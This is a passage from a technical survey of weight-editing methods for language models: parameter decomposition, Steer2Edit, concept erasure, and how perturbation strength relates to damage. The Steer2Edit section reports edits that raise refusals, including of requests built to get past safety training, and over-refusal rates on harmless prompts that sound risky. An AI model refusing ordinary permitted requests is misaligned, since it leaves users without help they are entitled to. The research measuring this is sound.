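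Goodfire's researchers would like more robustness but do not think it should be total, because unneeded subcomponents still produce a little random interference, and a long enough search can combine thousands of these small effects into a large one. They suggest requiring only that a decomposition withstand the changes people will actually make. By that standard, the high figures are not very worrying for an edit to one subcomponent, but they are more worrying for an edit that deletes or rescales dozens, since no one has established which combinations are safe.

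### Tying each part to an activation feature

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that VPD gets its training signal from the wrong place for large models, because it judges a subcomponent mainly by the model's final output, which may be dozens of layers away. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), judges a subcomponent by the output of the matrix it belongs to, and ties each weight component to one activation feature.

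ASPD trains a sparse encoder on the residual stream, as a sparse autoencoder does. The encoder activates about 32 features per token. A decoder uses them to rebuild the residual stream, and each active feature also switches on one weight component:

$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c \, u_c (v_c \cdot h)$$

Here $g_c$ is 1 if feature $c$ is active and 0 if it is not. Training minimises the error in $\hat y$ as an estimate of the matrix's true output $Wh$, together with the error in rebuilding the residual stream. A feature that is active on the names of news organisations, for instance, comes with a component that shows what the matrix writes when such names appear. (Other researchers use features from an existing sparse autoencoder to guide changes to the weights, without decomposing the weights themselves.)

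ASPD drops two of VPD's requirements. The components don't have to add up to the original matrix, and the output doesn't have to stay the same when arbitrary combinations of them are removed. This makes training easier but weakens the link between a component and the weights. Suppose the matrix is the single number 1 and the inputs are 1 and 2. Two components could each equal 1, with the first switched on only for the input 1 and the second only for the input 2. Each gives the correct output for its input, but they add up to 2. If a developer subtracts the first component from the weights, the matrix becomes 0, and so does the output for both inputs, even though that component was switched on for only one of them.

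Cao and colleagues tested whether restoring the requirements would help, using a related method called a PD Transcoder. It uses the read direction to determine when a component is active, while ASPD learns how to determine this separately. On Qwen-3-8B, an interpretability score fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when the components had to add up to the weights, and to 0.22 (chance is 0.20) when they had to survive random removals. They left both requirements out of ASPD, although they still think the second could make components easier to edit independently.

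### Scores on larger models

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of several models, including a feed-forward output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. Each decomposition had 36,864 components and was trained on 2 billion tokens.

Three scores measure how understandable the components are. In the odd-one-out test, a language model sees four excerpts in which one component is active and one excerpt from another component, and has to pick out the one from the other component. The overlap score measures how much two components are active on the same tokens, so a lower score means less duplication. For the meaning score, a language model rates from 1 to 3 how well a component's excerpts match those of the output feature it affects most, and the table gives the improvement in this rating over random pairs.

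| Model and method | Odd one out (chance 0.20) | Overlap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ASPD | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PD Transcoder | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-2-2B, VPD | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Qwen-3-8B, ASPD | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-3-8B, PD Transcoder | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-3-8B, VPD | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

ASPD clearly outperforms VPD on both models. It has a large advantage over the PD Transcoder on Gemma but none on Qwen, so much of its gain over VPD may come from training on the matrix's own output rather than from the tie to activation features. However, adding that training signal to VPD barely helped, raising its odd-one-out score to 0.25 on Gemma and 0.24 on Qwen.

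VPD's low scores might improve with better settings, since Cao and colleagues trained these versions themselves and gave the main losses the same weights in every model. When they ignored tokens where VPD's predicted importance was low, its score on the much smaller GPT-2 rose from 0.37 to 0.53, but its scores on Gemma and Qwen stayed close to chance. VPD's success with a 67-million-parameter model therefore doesn't yet extend to models of the size people usually want to steer.

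### Deleting components and checking what moves

The editing test starts from a separate sparse autoencoder, trained on the output of the decomposed matrix. Cao and colleagues picked a target feature, found the components with the largest estimated effect on it, and subtracted up to 50 of them from the weights. They then ran the edited model on a million tokens and looked at the tokens where the target feature was normally active. Localisation is the target's share of the total change across all features:

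$$\text{localisation} = \frac{\text{change in the target feature}}{\text{change in all features}}$$

They also deleted the same number of randomly chosen components and divided the localisation from the original deletion by the localisation from the random one. A ratio above 1 means that choosing components with the decomposition worked better than choosing them at random.

| Model and method | Localisation | Ratio to random deletions |
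|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ASPD | 1.3% | 2.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PD Transcoder | 1.2% | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, VPD | 0.4% | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, ASPD | 5.3% | 6.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B, PD Transcoder | 5.0% | 2.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, VPD | 2.0% | 0.9 |

VPD's deletions were no better than random ones on Qwen and worse on Gemma. ASPD's deletions were much better than random ones on both models, and its ratio rose to 11.1 when the test targeted several features of Qwen at once.

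The ratios make the edits look more precise than they were. Even in the best case, about 95% of the change was in untargeted features. The autoencoder has about 32 active features per token, so if an edit changed them all equally, the target would account for roughly 3% of the change. ASPD's 5.3% on Qwen is somewhat better than this baseline, and its 1.3% on Gemma is worse.

ASPD's lead on Qwen also comes mostly from its lower random baseline. Its localisation is 5.3%, almost the same as the PD Transcoder's 5.0%. Dividing these figures by the ratios suggests that random deletions reached only about 0.8% with ASPD, compared with 2% for the PD Transcoder. A low random baseline could mean that ASPD's components are more specialised, but it doesn't make the targeted edit cleaner.

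None of these tests measured the text that the edited models produced. The closest to a behavioural result is from GPT-2 small, where Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices into 442,368 components. They studied a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found an attention head that attends to the repeated name, John, and helps the model avoid answering with it. Removing one component from the head's query matrix and one from its key matrix strongly suppressed this attention pattern. This shows that the two components matter to a known mechanism, but not that editing them can change the model's answers in a chosen way.

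### How a subcomponent differs from a gradient atom

A subcomponent is part of what the model already computes, whereas an atom in Rosser's method is a direction in which training on a group of documents would change the model. Adding a subcomponent to the weights therefore has a different effect from adding an atom.

Adding a subcomponent at a strength of −1 removes it, and adding it at +1 doubles it. An atom has no such reference points, so no particular strength removes the behaviour. Once a model has learned a skill almost perfectly, further training on it produces very small gradients and hardly changes the weights, but the skill could still depend on large subcomponents.

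A VPD subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a single matrix, while one of Rosser's atoms spreads over matrices in every layer. The gradient-based directions of Chrisman and colleagues can also span several matrices. A behaviour that depends on many layers could therefore correspond to one atom but many subcomponents. Goodfire's researchers have a method for clustering subcomponents into larger components, but they found most subcomponents understandable individually and rarely used it.

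The two can be combined by expressing a gradient or an atom in terms of the subcomponents, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* proposes for future work. Take the matrix from the start of this section, whose first subcomponent is 3 in the top left corner, and suppose an atom's change to it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix} = 0.2\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

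The first term makes an existing subcomponent 20% stronger. The second term adds a new connection from the read direction of the first subcomponent to the write direction of the second subcomponent. Splitting an atom this way would show whether it mainly amplifies something the model already does or adds a new computation. For the bulleted-list atom, one could check whether it strengthens subcomponents that already produce lists.

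Rescaling existing subcomponents can account for only a small range of weight changes. The decomposed matrices in Goodfire's model have about 28 million weights but only 38,912 subcomponents, so the subcomponents' multipliers cover at most 0.14% of the independent directions in which those weights can change. Real training updates are probably better aligned with the subcomponents than random directions are, but how much better is unknown. If most of an atom lies outside the directions the subcomponents cover, the decomposition would explain little of the atom's effect. Alternatively, one could decompose the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning.

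Analysing Rosser's atoms this way would require decomposing the attention query and value matrices in Gemma-3 4B. ASPD's results suggest that one could find understandable components in a model of that size. But ASPD's components need not add up to the weights, so a statement such as "this atom makes component 12 stronger by 20%" would have no clear meaning.

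## How can a direction found in activations be written into the weights?

A steering vector specifies what to add to the activations. Turning it into a weight edit also requires choosing which components to change and which inputs should trigger the change. Sun and colleagues' *Steer2Edit* makes these choices with a formula. Researchers who want a model to forget a subject have instead used sparse autoencoders to find and rewrite the relevant weights.

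### Deriving the edit for one component

Sun and colleagues treat each attention head's output matrix and each feed-forward neuron as a separate component. A component $W$ takes an input $h$ and adds $Wh$ to the residual stream. (For a neuron, $h$ is a single number and $W$ a single column.) In every layer they compute one steering vector from the attention block's outputs and another from the feed-forward block's. Each component then gets a rank-one edit based on the vector $v$ for its own block:

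$$\Delta W = \lambda \, u k^\top$$

The direction $u$ is what the edit writes, $k$ determines which inputs trigger it, and $\lambda$ sets its size and sign.

First, the edit must change the output only along $v$. For an input $h$, the edit shifts the output by $\lambda u (k \cdot h)$. Any part of $u$ perpendicular to $v$ would appear in the output whenever $k \cdot h$ is not zero, so $u$ must be a multiple of $v$. Sun and colleagues use $\hat v$, which is $v$ scaled to length 1.

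To choose $k$, Sun and colleagues assume that the edit should be largest on the inputs where the component already contributes most along the steering vector. On input $h$, this contribution is $\hat v^\top W h$, and they look for the $k$ that makes $k \cdot h$ correlate most strongly with it, regardless of sign. Since $\hat v^\top W h$ is the inner product of $W^\top \hat v$ and $h$, choosing $k = W^\top \hat v$ makes the correlation perfect. They scale this vector to length 1 as well.

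For the size, they score each component by the cosine $g = \cos(v, W\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is its average input. A score near 1 means that the component usually writes along $v$, and a score near −1 means that it usually writes against it. They then choose $\lambda$ to maximise

$$g\lambda - \rho\left(\beta|\lambda| + \frac{1-\beta}{2}\lambda^2\right)$$

A larger $\rho$ makes all edits smaller, and a larger $\beta$ (their α) confines them to fewer components. For positive $\lambda$ the slope is $g - \rho\beta - \rho(1-\beta)\lambda$, which is zero at $\lambda = (g - \rho\beta)/(\rho(1-\beta))$. This solution is positive only if $g$ is greater than $\rho\beta$. The negative case is its mirror image, so

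$$\lambda = \text{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\beta, \, 0)}{\rho(1-\beta)}$$

Any component with $|g|$ below the threshold $\rho\beta$ stays as it was.

Substituting $u$ and $k$ into the edit gives a simpler description of the whole method:

$$W + \Delta W = \left(I + \frac{\lambda}{\|W^\top \hat v\|}\,\hat v \hat v^\top\right) W$$

The edit multiplies the part of the component's output that lies along $v$ by $1 + \lambda/\|W^\top \hat v\|$ and leaves the rest of the output unchanged.

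### The formula with small numbers

Suppose an attention head has

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat v = (1, 0), \qquad \bar h = (1, 0.5)$$

The input direction $W^\top \hat v$ is the top row, (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. The head's average output is (1, 0.75), so $g = 1/1.25 = 0.8$. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.4 and $\lambda = (0.8 - 0.4)/0.4 = 1$. The edit therefore doubles the top row to (1.2, 1.6). The last column shows the result of activation steering, which would add $\hat v$ to every output.

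| Input | Original output | After the edit | With $\hat v$ added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.75) | (2, 0.75) | (2, 0.75) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.6, −0.5) | (−1.2, −0.5) | (0.4, −0.5) |

The two methods agree on the average input. On the second input, the head writes nothing along $v$, so the edit has nothing to amplify. On the third, the head writes against $v$, and the edit makes it do so twice as strongly.

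If the top row were (−0.6, −0.8) instead, $g$ would be −0.8 and $\lambda$ would be −1. The multiplier would be zero, and the edit would delete the head's output along $v$. If all the head's weights were also half as large, $g$ and $\lambda$ would stay the same because a cosine doesn't depend on length. But the multiplier would be $1 - 1/0.5 = -1$, which would reverse the head's output along $v$. The formula therefore makes proportionally larger changes to components with smaller weights.

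### What the edits achieved

Sun and colleagues tested the method on three behaviours, with two models for each:

- Refusing harmful requests, including ones designed to get past a model's safety training (Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct). The steering vectors came from refusals of harmful requests minus helpful answers to ordinary questions.
- Preferring a true answer to a plausible false one on TruthfulQA (Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B). Another language model sorted the models' own answers into true and false to define the vectors.
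- Reasoning at less length (Qwen3-4B-Thinking and OpenMath-Nemotron-7B). The vectors came from the shortest 5% of solutions to school mathematics problems minus the longest 5%.

The weight edits were compared with three kinds of activation steering. One adds vectors in every layer, one adds a single vector a third of the way through the model, and one adjusts the steering to the current activation. When performance on unrelated tests was matched, the edits beat the strongest of these by an average of 17.2% on refusals, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning.

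The search for settings may account for part of this advantage. Sun and colleagues first tried 125 combinations of three settings ($\beta$, $\rho$ for attention, and $\rho$ for feed-forward neurons). They discarded models that failed on 20 simple prompts, then searched a finer grid around the promising settings. They ranked the candidates on validation data by the target behaviour alone. For the steering method that acts in every layer, they varied only the strength, which gave them fewer chances to find a favourable compromise.

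Matching performance also means matching a steered model, which may already be worse than the original. The next table therefore compares edited models with the unedited ones. Utility is average accuracy on school mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. Qwen2.5-VL also accepts images, but only its language part was edited and tested.

| Model | Target behaviour | Target: before → after | Utility: before → after |
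|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 49.9% → 88.2% | 35.5% → 28.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | Refusal | 66.6% → 97.0% | 51.8% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Refusal | 73.9% → 98.2% | 76.6% → 76.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Truthfulness | 40.3% → 53.1% | 65.8% → 62.7% |

The edit greatly increased refusals on Llama-2-70B, beating the best steering result by 17.6 points, but the model's score on school mathematics fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the edit caused almost no loss in performance.

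A model can also raise its refusal rate by refusing more of everything, and the steering vector could contribute to this because the two sets of examples it contrasts differ in subject matter as well as in refusal. Sun and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 harmless prompts that sound risky. The original model refused 60.1% of them and the edited one 66.4%. The best evidence that the edit is selective is the comparison with activation steering, which refused a similar share of these prompts (65.8%) but only 60.5% of harmful requests, compared with 88.1% for the edit.

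The truthfulness result is weaker than it looks. With two answers to choose from, guessing would give 50%, so the edit moved Llama-3-8B from below chance to slightly above it. An edit that merely weakened the model's preferences would also raise the score. In fact, a variant without the sparsity penalty scored 0% on all three utility tests but 57.95% on truthfulness, higher than the intended edit. The intended edit kept most of the model's utility, so it did not simply break the model, but the test can't show how much of the gain is truthfulness. (The reported percentages also fit a test set of 409 questions. That is all that remains of TruthfulQA's 817 after 408 went into the vectors, so it is unclear which questions served to choose the settings.)

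Shorter reasoning also came with lower accuracy. The edited Qwen3-4B averaged 3,467 tokens per answer and was right 79.0% of the time, while a variant with a different input direction averaged 5,351 tokens and was right 88.0% of the time. Most of the difference came from a set of graduate-level science questions, where accuracy was 44.4% for the intended edit and 67.5% for the variant.

### Does the input direction matter?

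Sun and colleagues also replaced $W^\top v$ with the component's average input. The edit then responds most to typical inputs rather than to inputs for which the component writes along $v$, so it acts more like adding a constant vector.

| Model and target | $W^\top v$: target | $W^\top v$: utility | Average input: target | Average input: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 88.2% | 28.0% | 87.9% | 21.8% |
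| Mistral-7B, refusal | 73.2% | 40.2% | 77.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 57.0% | 44.4% | 55.8% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, truthfulness | 53.1% | 62.7% | 50.4% | 25.3% |

Three of the four models kept more of their abilities with $W^\top v$, so the trigger seems to matter. Gemma showed no clear difference.

Scoring components with an unnormalised inner product instead of a cosine nearly destroyed most of the models. Layers differ greatly in the length of their outputs, so without normalisation those with the longest outputs dominate the edit. Unnormalised scores can also be much larger overall, which alone would make the edits too strong, so this result doesn't prove that the cosine ranks components better.

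The edits for refusal and truthfulness were mostly confined to a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over feed-forward neurons in many layers. When Sun and colleagues restricted the edits to one type of component, editing attention heads had the larger effect on refusal and truthfulness, and editing feed-forward neurons had the larger effect on reasoning length.

### Comparisons with training and fact editing

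To compare steering with training, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of the desired behaviour. Rank-one LoRA had almost no effect. Full fine-tuning made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and shortened reasoning about as effectively as activation steering. These baselines are weak because the training sets were small, the LoRA adapters had the lowest possible rank, and training used only examples of the desired behaviour, while the steering vectors also used the contrasting examples.

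They also tried AlphaEdit, which changes facts stored in a model without changing its responses to a set of other texts. They adapted it to store refusals in one feed-forward matrix, but Llama-2-7B's refusal rate rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%. A method confined to one feed-forward matrix was unlikely to work, since their own method put refusal edits mainly in attention heads across several layers.

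AUSteer, which rescales selected activations while the model runs, was a stronger competitor. On Llama-2-7B, one AUSteer setting reached 77.2% refusals with 30.2% utility, while the weight edit reached 88.2% with 28.0%. Another setting matched the weight edit's refusals but had only 16.0% utility. Each method chooses its own components, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of editing weights from the effect of choosing better components.

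### Erasing a concept with sparse autoencoder features

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes knowledge editing, which replaces one stored fact with another, from concept erasure, which removes a whole subject such as Harry Potter or uranium. Listing every fact about a subject is impractical, so Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues look for the subject's features in the weights, using a method they call PISCES (*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, 2025).

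A feed-forward block's output is the sum of its neurons' output weight vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. A sparse autoencoder trained on these outputs should therefore also be able to describe a single weight vector. PISCES uses this in four steps.

1. It computes which tokens' scores each feature raises or lowers most. If more than four of these tokens belong to the subject, the feature becomes a candidate. A person then discards features that also cover other subjects, and the method drops any whose removal harms general knowledge.
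2. It applies the autoencoder's encoder to every neuron's column. This gives each neuron a coefficient for each feature.
3. It selects the neurons whose coefficient is at least a set fraction of the largest one for that feature.
4. It replaces the coefficient with a negative number, between 4 and 50 times the largest original coefficient, and rebuilds the column from the altered list.

The last step goes far beyond deletion. If the largest coefficient is 1 and the multiplier is 10, every selected neuron ends up with a coefficient of −10 and writes strongly against the subject. Some neurons have negative activations on texts about the subject, so the same change would make them promote it. PISCES therefore checks the usual sign of each neuron's activations and reverses the edit where necessary.

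Rebuilding a column loses whatever the autoencoder fails to represent, so the method edits only selected neurons. Across the 11 subjects tested, erasing a subject with more selected features tended to leave the model with a lower score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation −0.64). Erasure worked best for subjects that the features matched closely, such as golf and baseball, and worst for those they didn't, such as uranium.

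### Accuracy and relearning

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the edited models on each erased subject and on similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the erased subject was Harry Potter. They then removed sentences that might contain the answers from texts about the erased subject, fine-tuned the models on what remained, and tested them again. If accuracy recovers, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. The table gives results as a percentage of the unedited model's score. RMU, a leading fine-tuning method, scrambles the activations on texts about the subject.

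| Model and method | Erased subject | Similar subjects | MMLU | Erased subject after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU are indistinguishable until relearning, which almost completely reverses RMU's erasure. PISCES resists relearning better, but Llama still regains at least half of its lost accuracy, and Gemma regains a large share.

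*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports less favourable results for PISCES. It retested the method on eight subjects and added multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The edited models could seldom produce the right answer but often still recognised it. With settings chosen for multiple choice, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 62.0% to 6.5% on Gemma and from 74.5% to 5.3% on Llama, while multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 74.2% to 60.5% on Gemma and from 86.2% to 51.5% on Llama.

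*Understanding AI from the Inside* says PISCES reduces accuracy to near chance, but this is true only for the first kind of question, possibly because PISCES picks features by the words they promote and then edits the weights to suppress those words. This makes it hard for a model to say "Dumbledore" but may not stop it from choosing option B.

The retest also showed more damage to knowledge of similar subjects. Both models lost about half their accuracy on open questions about those subjects. With settings chosen for open questions instead, the models kept 75% and 83% of their original accuracy on these questions, but they also kept more knowledge of the erased subject.

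### Editing the token embeddings

Suslik and colleagues suspected that relearning is easy partly because earlier methods leave the token embeddings alone, the vectors that the model looks up for each input token. Their method, EMBER, decomposes the embeddings into sparse sums of shared vectors and identifies the ones that mainly occur in the subject's own vocabulary. It then subtracts these from the relevant tokens:

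$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in \text{subject}} c_{it}\, z_i$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, the $z_i$ are the shared vectors and the $c_{it}$ are their coefficients. Unlike PISCES, this method keeps the part of the embedding that the decomposition doesn't capture. A strength $\delta$ of 1 would remove the subject's contribution exactly, but erasure kept improving up to a strength of about 50, so this method also overshoots.

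EMBER can be added to other methods, such as *CRISP* (2025), which selects autoencoder features that are more active on the subject than on other texts and fine-tunes the model to suppress them. Another is SNMF, which decomposes feed-forward activations and removes the subject's directions from both the neurons' inputs and their outputs. The output edit is the same operation as Steer2Edit with a negative $\lambda$. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy over 18 subjects. Before editing, Gemma scored 73.3% and Llama 84.4%.

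| Method | Gemma: erased → relearned | Llama: erased → relearned |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 43.4% → 56% | 22.8% → 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 29.9% → 47% | 22.2% → 47% |
| *CRISP* | 32.9% → 55% | 36.9% → 76% |
| *CRISP* with EMBER | 29.2% → 42% | 26.9% → 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 37.7% → about 44% | 29.1% → 35% |

The last row shows the smallest recovery on both models, but that setting also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 65.0% to 60.4% and its accuracy on similar subjects from 92.4% to 76.4%.

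As a control, Suslik and colleagues edited the same tokens with random noise scaled to the size of EMBER's edits. Llama still answered 76.9% of the questions about the erased subject after the noise edits, compared with 45.8% after EMBER alone. The direction of the edit therefore matters as well as the choice of tokens.

Sparse autoencoders did not work well for finding these directions. An existing autoencoder trained on activations had usable features for only four of eight subjects. For Harry Potter, it had features for magic and witchcraft but none for the characters' names. Autoencoders trained directly on the embeddings found more features, but removing them erased much less. A vocabulary has a fixed number of vectors to train on, far fewer than the activations from a large body of text.

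### What a sparse feature loses in the weights

When steering activations, an operator can limit the intervention to the few tokens where a sparse feature is active. After a weight edit, the edited neuron applies the change whenever that neuron is active, in proportion to its activation, whether or not the feature is active.

Suppose an edit changes a neuron's coefficient for a feature from 1 to −10, a change of −11. In a passage of text, the neuron has an activation of 1 on three tokens about the subject and 0.2 on 50 unrelated tokens. The edit shifts the output by 11 on each of the three tokens and by 2.2 on each of the 50. These shifts total 33 on the subject tokens and 110 on the unrelated ones, so more than three-quarters of the change falls on unrelated tokens.

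The edit can also disrupt neurons whose contributions cancel. On an unrelated token, one neuron might write +1 of the feature and another −1, for a sum of zero. If PISCES selects only the first neuron and changes its coefficient to −10, the sum becomes −11. Checking where the autoencoder feature is active before the edit would not reveal this problem, because the feature is inactive on this token. To detect it, one has to run the edited model on varied text and measure how its features change, as Cao and colleagues do in their localisation test.

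An embedding edit acts only where one of the edited tokens occurs, so its trigger is more precise. EMBER changed at most 174 tokens on Llama, about 0.14% of the vocabulary. But a token has the same embedding in every context, so an edit applies to every use of the token. After Suslik and colleagues erased Valentine's Day from Llama with SNMF and EMBER, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Gemma with Harry Potter erased could still answer a question about Prince Harry. The most serious failures occurred mostly on words used almost only for the erased subject. Methods that don't edit embeddings had similar trouble. For example, after *CRISP* erased gambling from Llama, the model gave a confused answer about the blackjack oak, a tree.

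One could preserve the switch by adding a feed-forward neuron that reads the feature's encoder direction, stays off below a threshold and writes the desired change. This would slightly alter the model's architecture, and neither PISCES nor EMBER adds such a neuron.

Steer2Edit could also use a sparse feature's direction, but its scoring rule would need to change because it uses each head's average output. Suppose the feature's direction is (1, 0), and a head writes (5, 1) on the 1% of tokens where the feature is active and (0, 1) elsewhere. On the active tokens, the cosine between the head's output and the direction is 0.98. But the head's average output is (0.05, 1), which gives a cosine of only 0.05. With the threshold of 0.4 from the earlier example, Steer2Edit would not edit this head, even though it is the kind of component one would want to edit. Averaging only over tokens where the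 feature is active would avoid this.

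## How strong can a weight perturbation be before it damages the model?

No single strength marks the limit, because the same strength can be harmless along one direction and ruinous along another. The damage depends mainly on curvature. Adding a direction $v$ to the weights changes the loss on a reference text by roughly

$$L(\theta + \alpha v) - L(\theta) \approx \alpha\, g^\top v + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^\top H v$$

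where $g$ is the gradient of that loss and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives. The number $v^\top H v$ is the curvature along $v$ when $v$ has length 1.

### Equal strengths, unequal damage

The table gives the quadratic term for two directions of length 1, with curvatures of 100 and 1.

| Strength α | Cost at curvature 100 | Cost at curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
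| 1 | 50 | 0.5 |

At a strength of 0.1 the costs are 0.5 and 0.005. A loss increase of 0.5 makes the tokens of the text about 39% less likely on average, while an increase of 0.005 is barely noticeable. Scaling all vectors to the same length therefore doesn't make their strengths comparable. To spend the same cost $c$ on every direction, one can set

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{v^\top H v}}$$

which gives the flat direction ten times the strength of the sharp one.

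Estimating the curvature along a single direction $v$ takes little compute if the Fisher matrix replaces $H$, because it requires only the inner products of $v$ with a sample of gradients, not the full matrix. The quadratic formula is unreliable at large strengths, so it is safer there to raise the strength step by step and stop when the model's predictions on varied text have changed by a preset amount.

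A good result at a small strength is weak evidence about a larger one, because the linear term can outweigh the curvature term at first. With a slope $g^\top v$ of −0.2 and a curvature of 1, the loss falls until the strength reaches 0.2, then rises, passing its starting value at 0.4.

If Rosser divided by the square roots of the curvatures again when mapping the atoms back to the weights, the predicted increase in loss from each atom is $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2$, or 50 at the highest strength tested. An increase that large would wreck any model, yet the share of bulleted answers kept rising with strength. Either the vectors have a different scale, or the quadratic formula fails at much lower strengths, or the text broke down in a way the bullet detector missed. Rosser leaves a principled choice of strength to future work.

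Activation steering has the same problem. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) steers models towards a chosen language. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a strength of 1 was enough at early layers, where strong steering made the text incoherent, but the best strength around layer 20 was 5. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), language steering at the last layer tested scored close to zero at every strength, so raising the strength could not make up for a poor choice of layer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) also predicts from theory that a vector's effect need not grow steadily with its strength, and tests its predictions on eleven models.

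The strength that scores best on the target can already be too high. In *From Black Box to Controller* (2026), GPT-2 continued negative prompts positively 99.19% of the time at the best setting, but the perplexity of its output rose from 29.28 to 125.80, an increase in loss of about 1.5 nats per token.

### How CrispEdit avoids the sharp directions

Another approach is to restrict the directions instead of the strength. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, fine-tune a model on new facts while blocking movement along directions of high curvature. They want the lowest possible loss on the edits, subject to a limit on how much the model changes elsewhere:

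$$\min_\theta L_{\text{edit}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\theta, \theta_0) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model, and $D$ measures change on a set of reference texts. Ikram and colleagues use a Bregman divergence for $D$, which subtracts the linear part of the change in loss. For next-token prediction, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, so its leading term is quadratic whether or not training had converged. The change in loss itself would have a linear term unless the model had been trained to an optimum.

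The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the original model on Wikipedia extracts and estimate the curvature with K-FAC. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this covers the feed-forward output matrices of five layers.
2. Mark the sharpest axes, as many as it takes to account for a share $\gamma$ of the total curvature.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of edits, rotate it onto the axes, set the marked entries to zero and rotate it back.
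4. Update the weights with the result and return to step 3.

For example, suppose four axes have curvatures of 100, 20, 5 and 1, and the gradient along them is (3, 2, 1, 1). With $\gamma = 0.9$, the method zeroes the gradient along the first two axes, which hold 95% of the curvature, leaving (0, 0, 1, 1). With $\gamma = 0.7$, it zeroes only the first component. Dividing by the curvatures, as in $F^{-1}\nabla m$, would instead give (0.03, 0.1, 0.2, 1), which keeps some of the gradient along every axis.

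AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave a matrix's output the same on the reference texts. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for any single matrix, this condition is stricter than theirs. It rules out even changes to the matrix's output that are harmless because they have no effect on later layers.

They tested the methods by making 3,000 factual edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The next table gives results for ZsRE, one of three sets of facts. The edited model answered questions first in a short question-and-answer template and then with no template, and another language model judged whether its answers were correct.

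| Method | Edits, with template | Edits, bare question | Following instructions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 9.9% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 47.7% | 45.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 67.9% | 76.0% |

CrispEdit took about 4 minutes, while AlphaEdit took more than 7 hours. CrispEdit's editing advantage in this table is not consistent across sets of facts. On bare questions, AlphaEdit beat CrispEdit by 50.5% to 38.4% on a second set and by 73.9% to 28.4% on a third.

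Ikram and colleagues report an average loss of general ability below 1%. Accuracy on science questions fell by 3 or 4 points on all three sets, but gains in mathematics largely offset this in the average. They used only 200 questions per benchmark, so changes of this size could be due to chance. The protection of general ability was clearly weaker in a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, where the ZsRE edits lowered instruction following from 48.3% to 32.8% and science accuracy from 52.0% to 42.0%.

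The threshold also matters more than their description of the method as robust implies. On the second set of facts, CounterFact, a looser constraint damaged the model and a tighter one prevented it from learning:

| Share of curvature blocked (γ) | Edits, with template | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.5% | 43.5% |
| 0.9 | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| 0.99 | 51.6% | 76.5% |

The edit score at 0.5 is probably low because a damaged model cannot generate the facts it has learned, even though a looser constraint should make them easier to learn. Ordinary fine-tuning on ZsRE scored 99.1% when the model was given the correct answer up to each token and had to predict only the next one, but far lower when it had to generate the whole answer itself. One fine-tuned model, asked about the status of a bird, repeated "endangered species" over and over.

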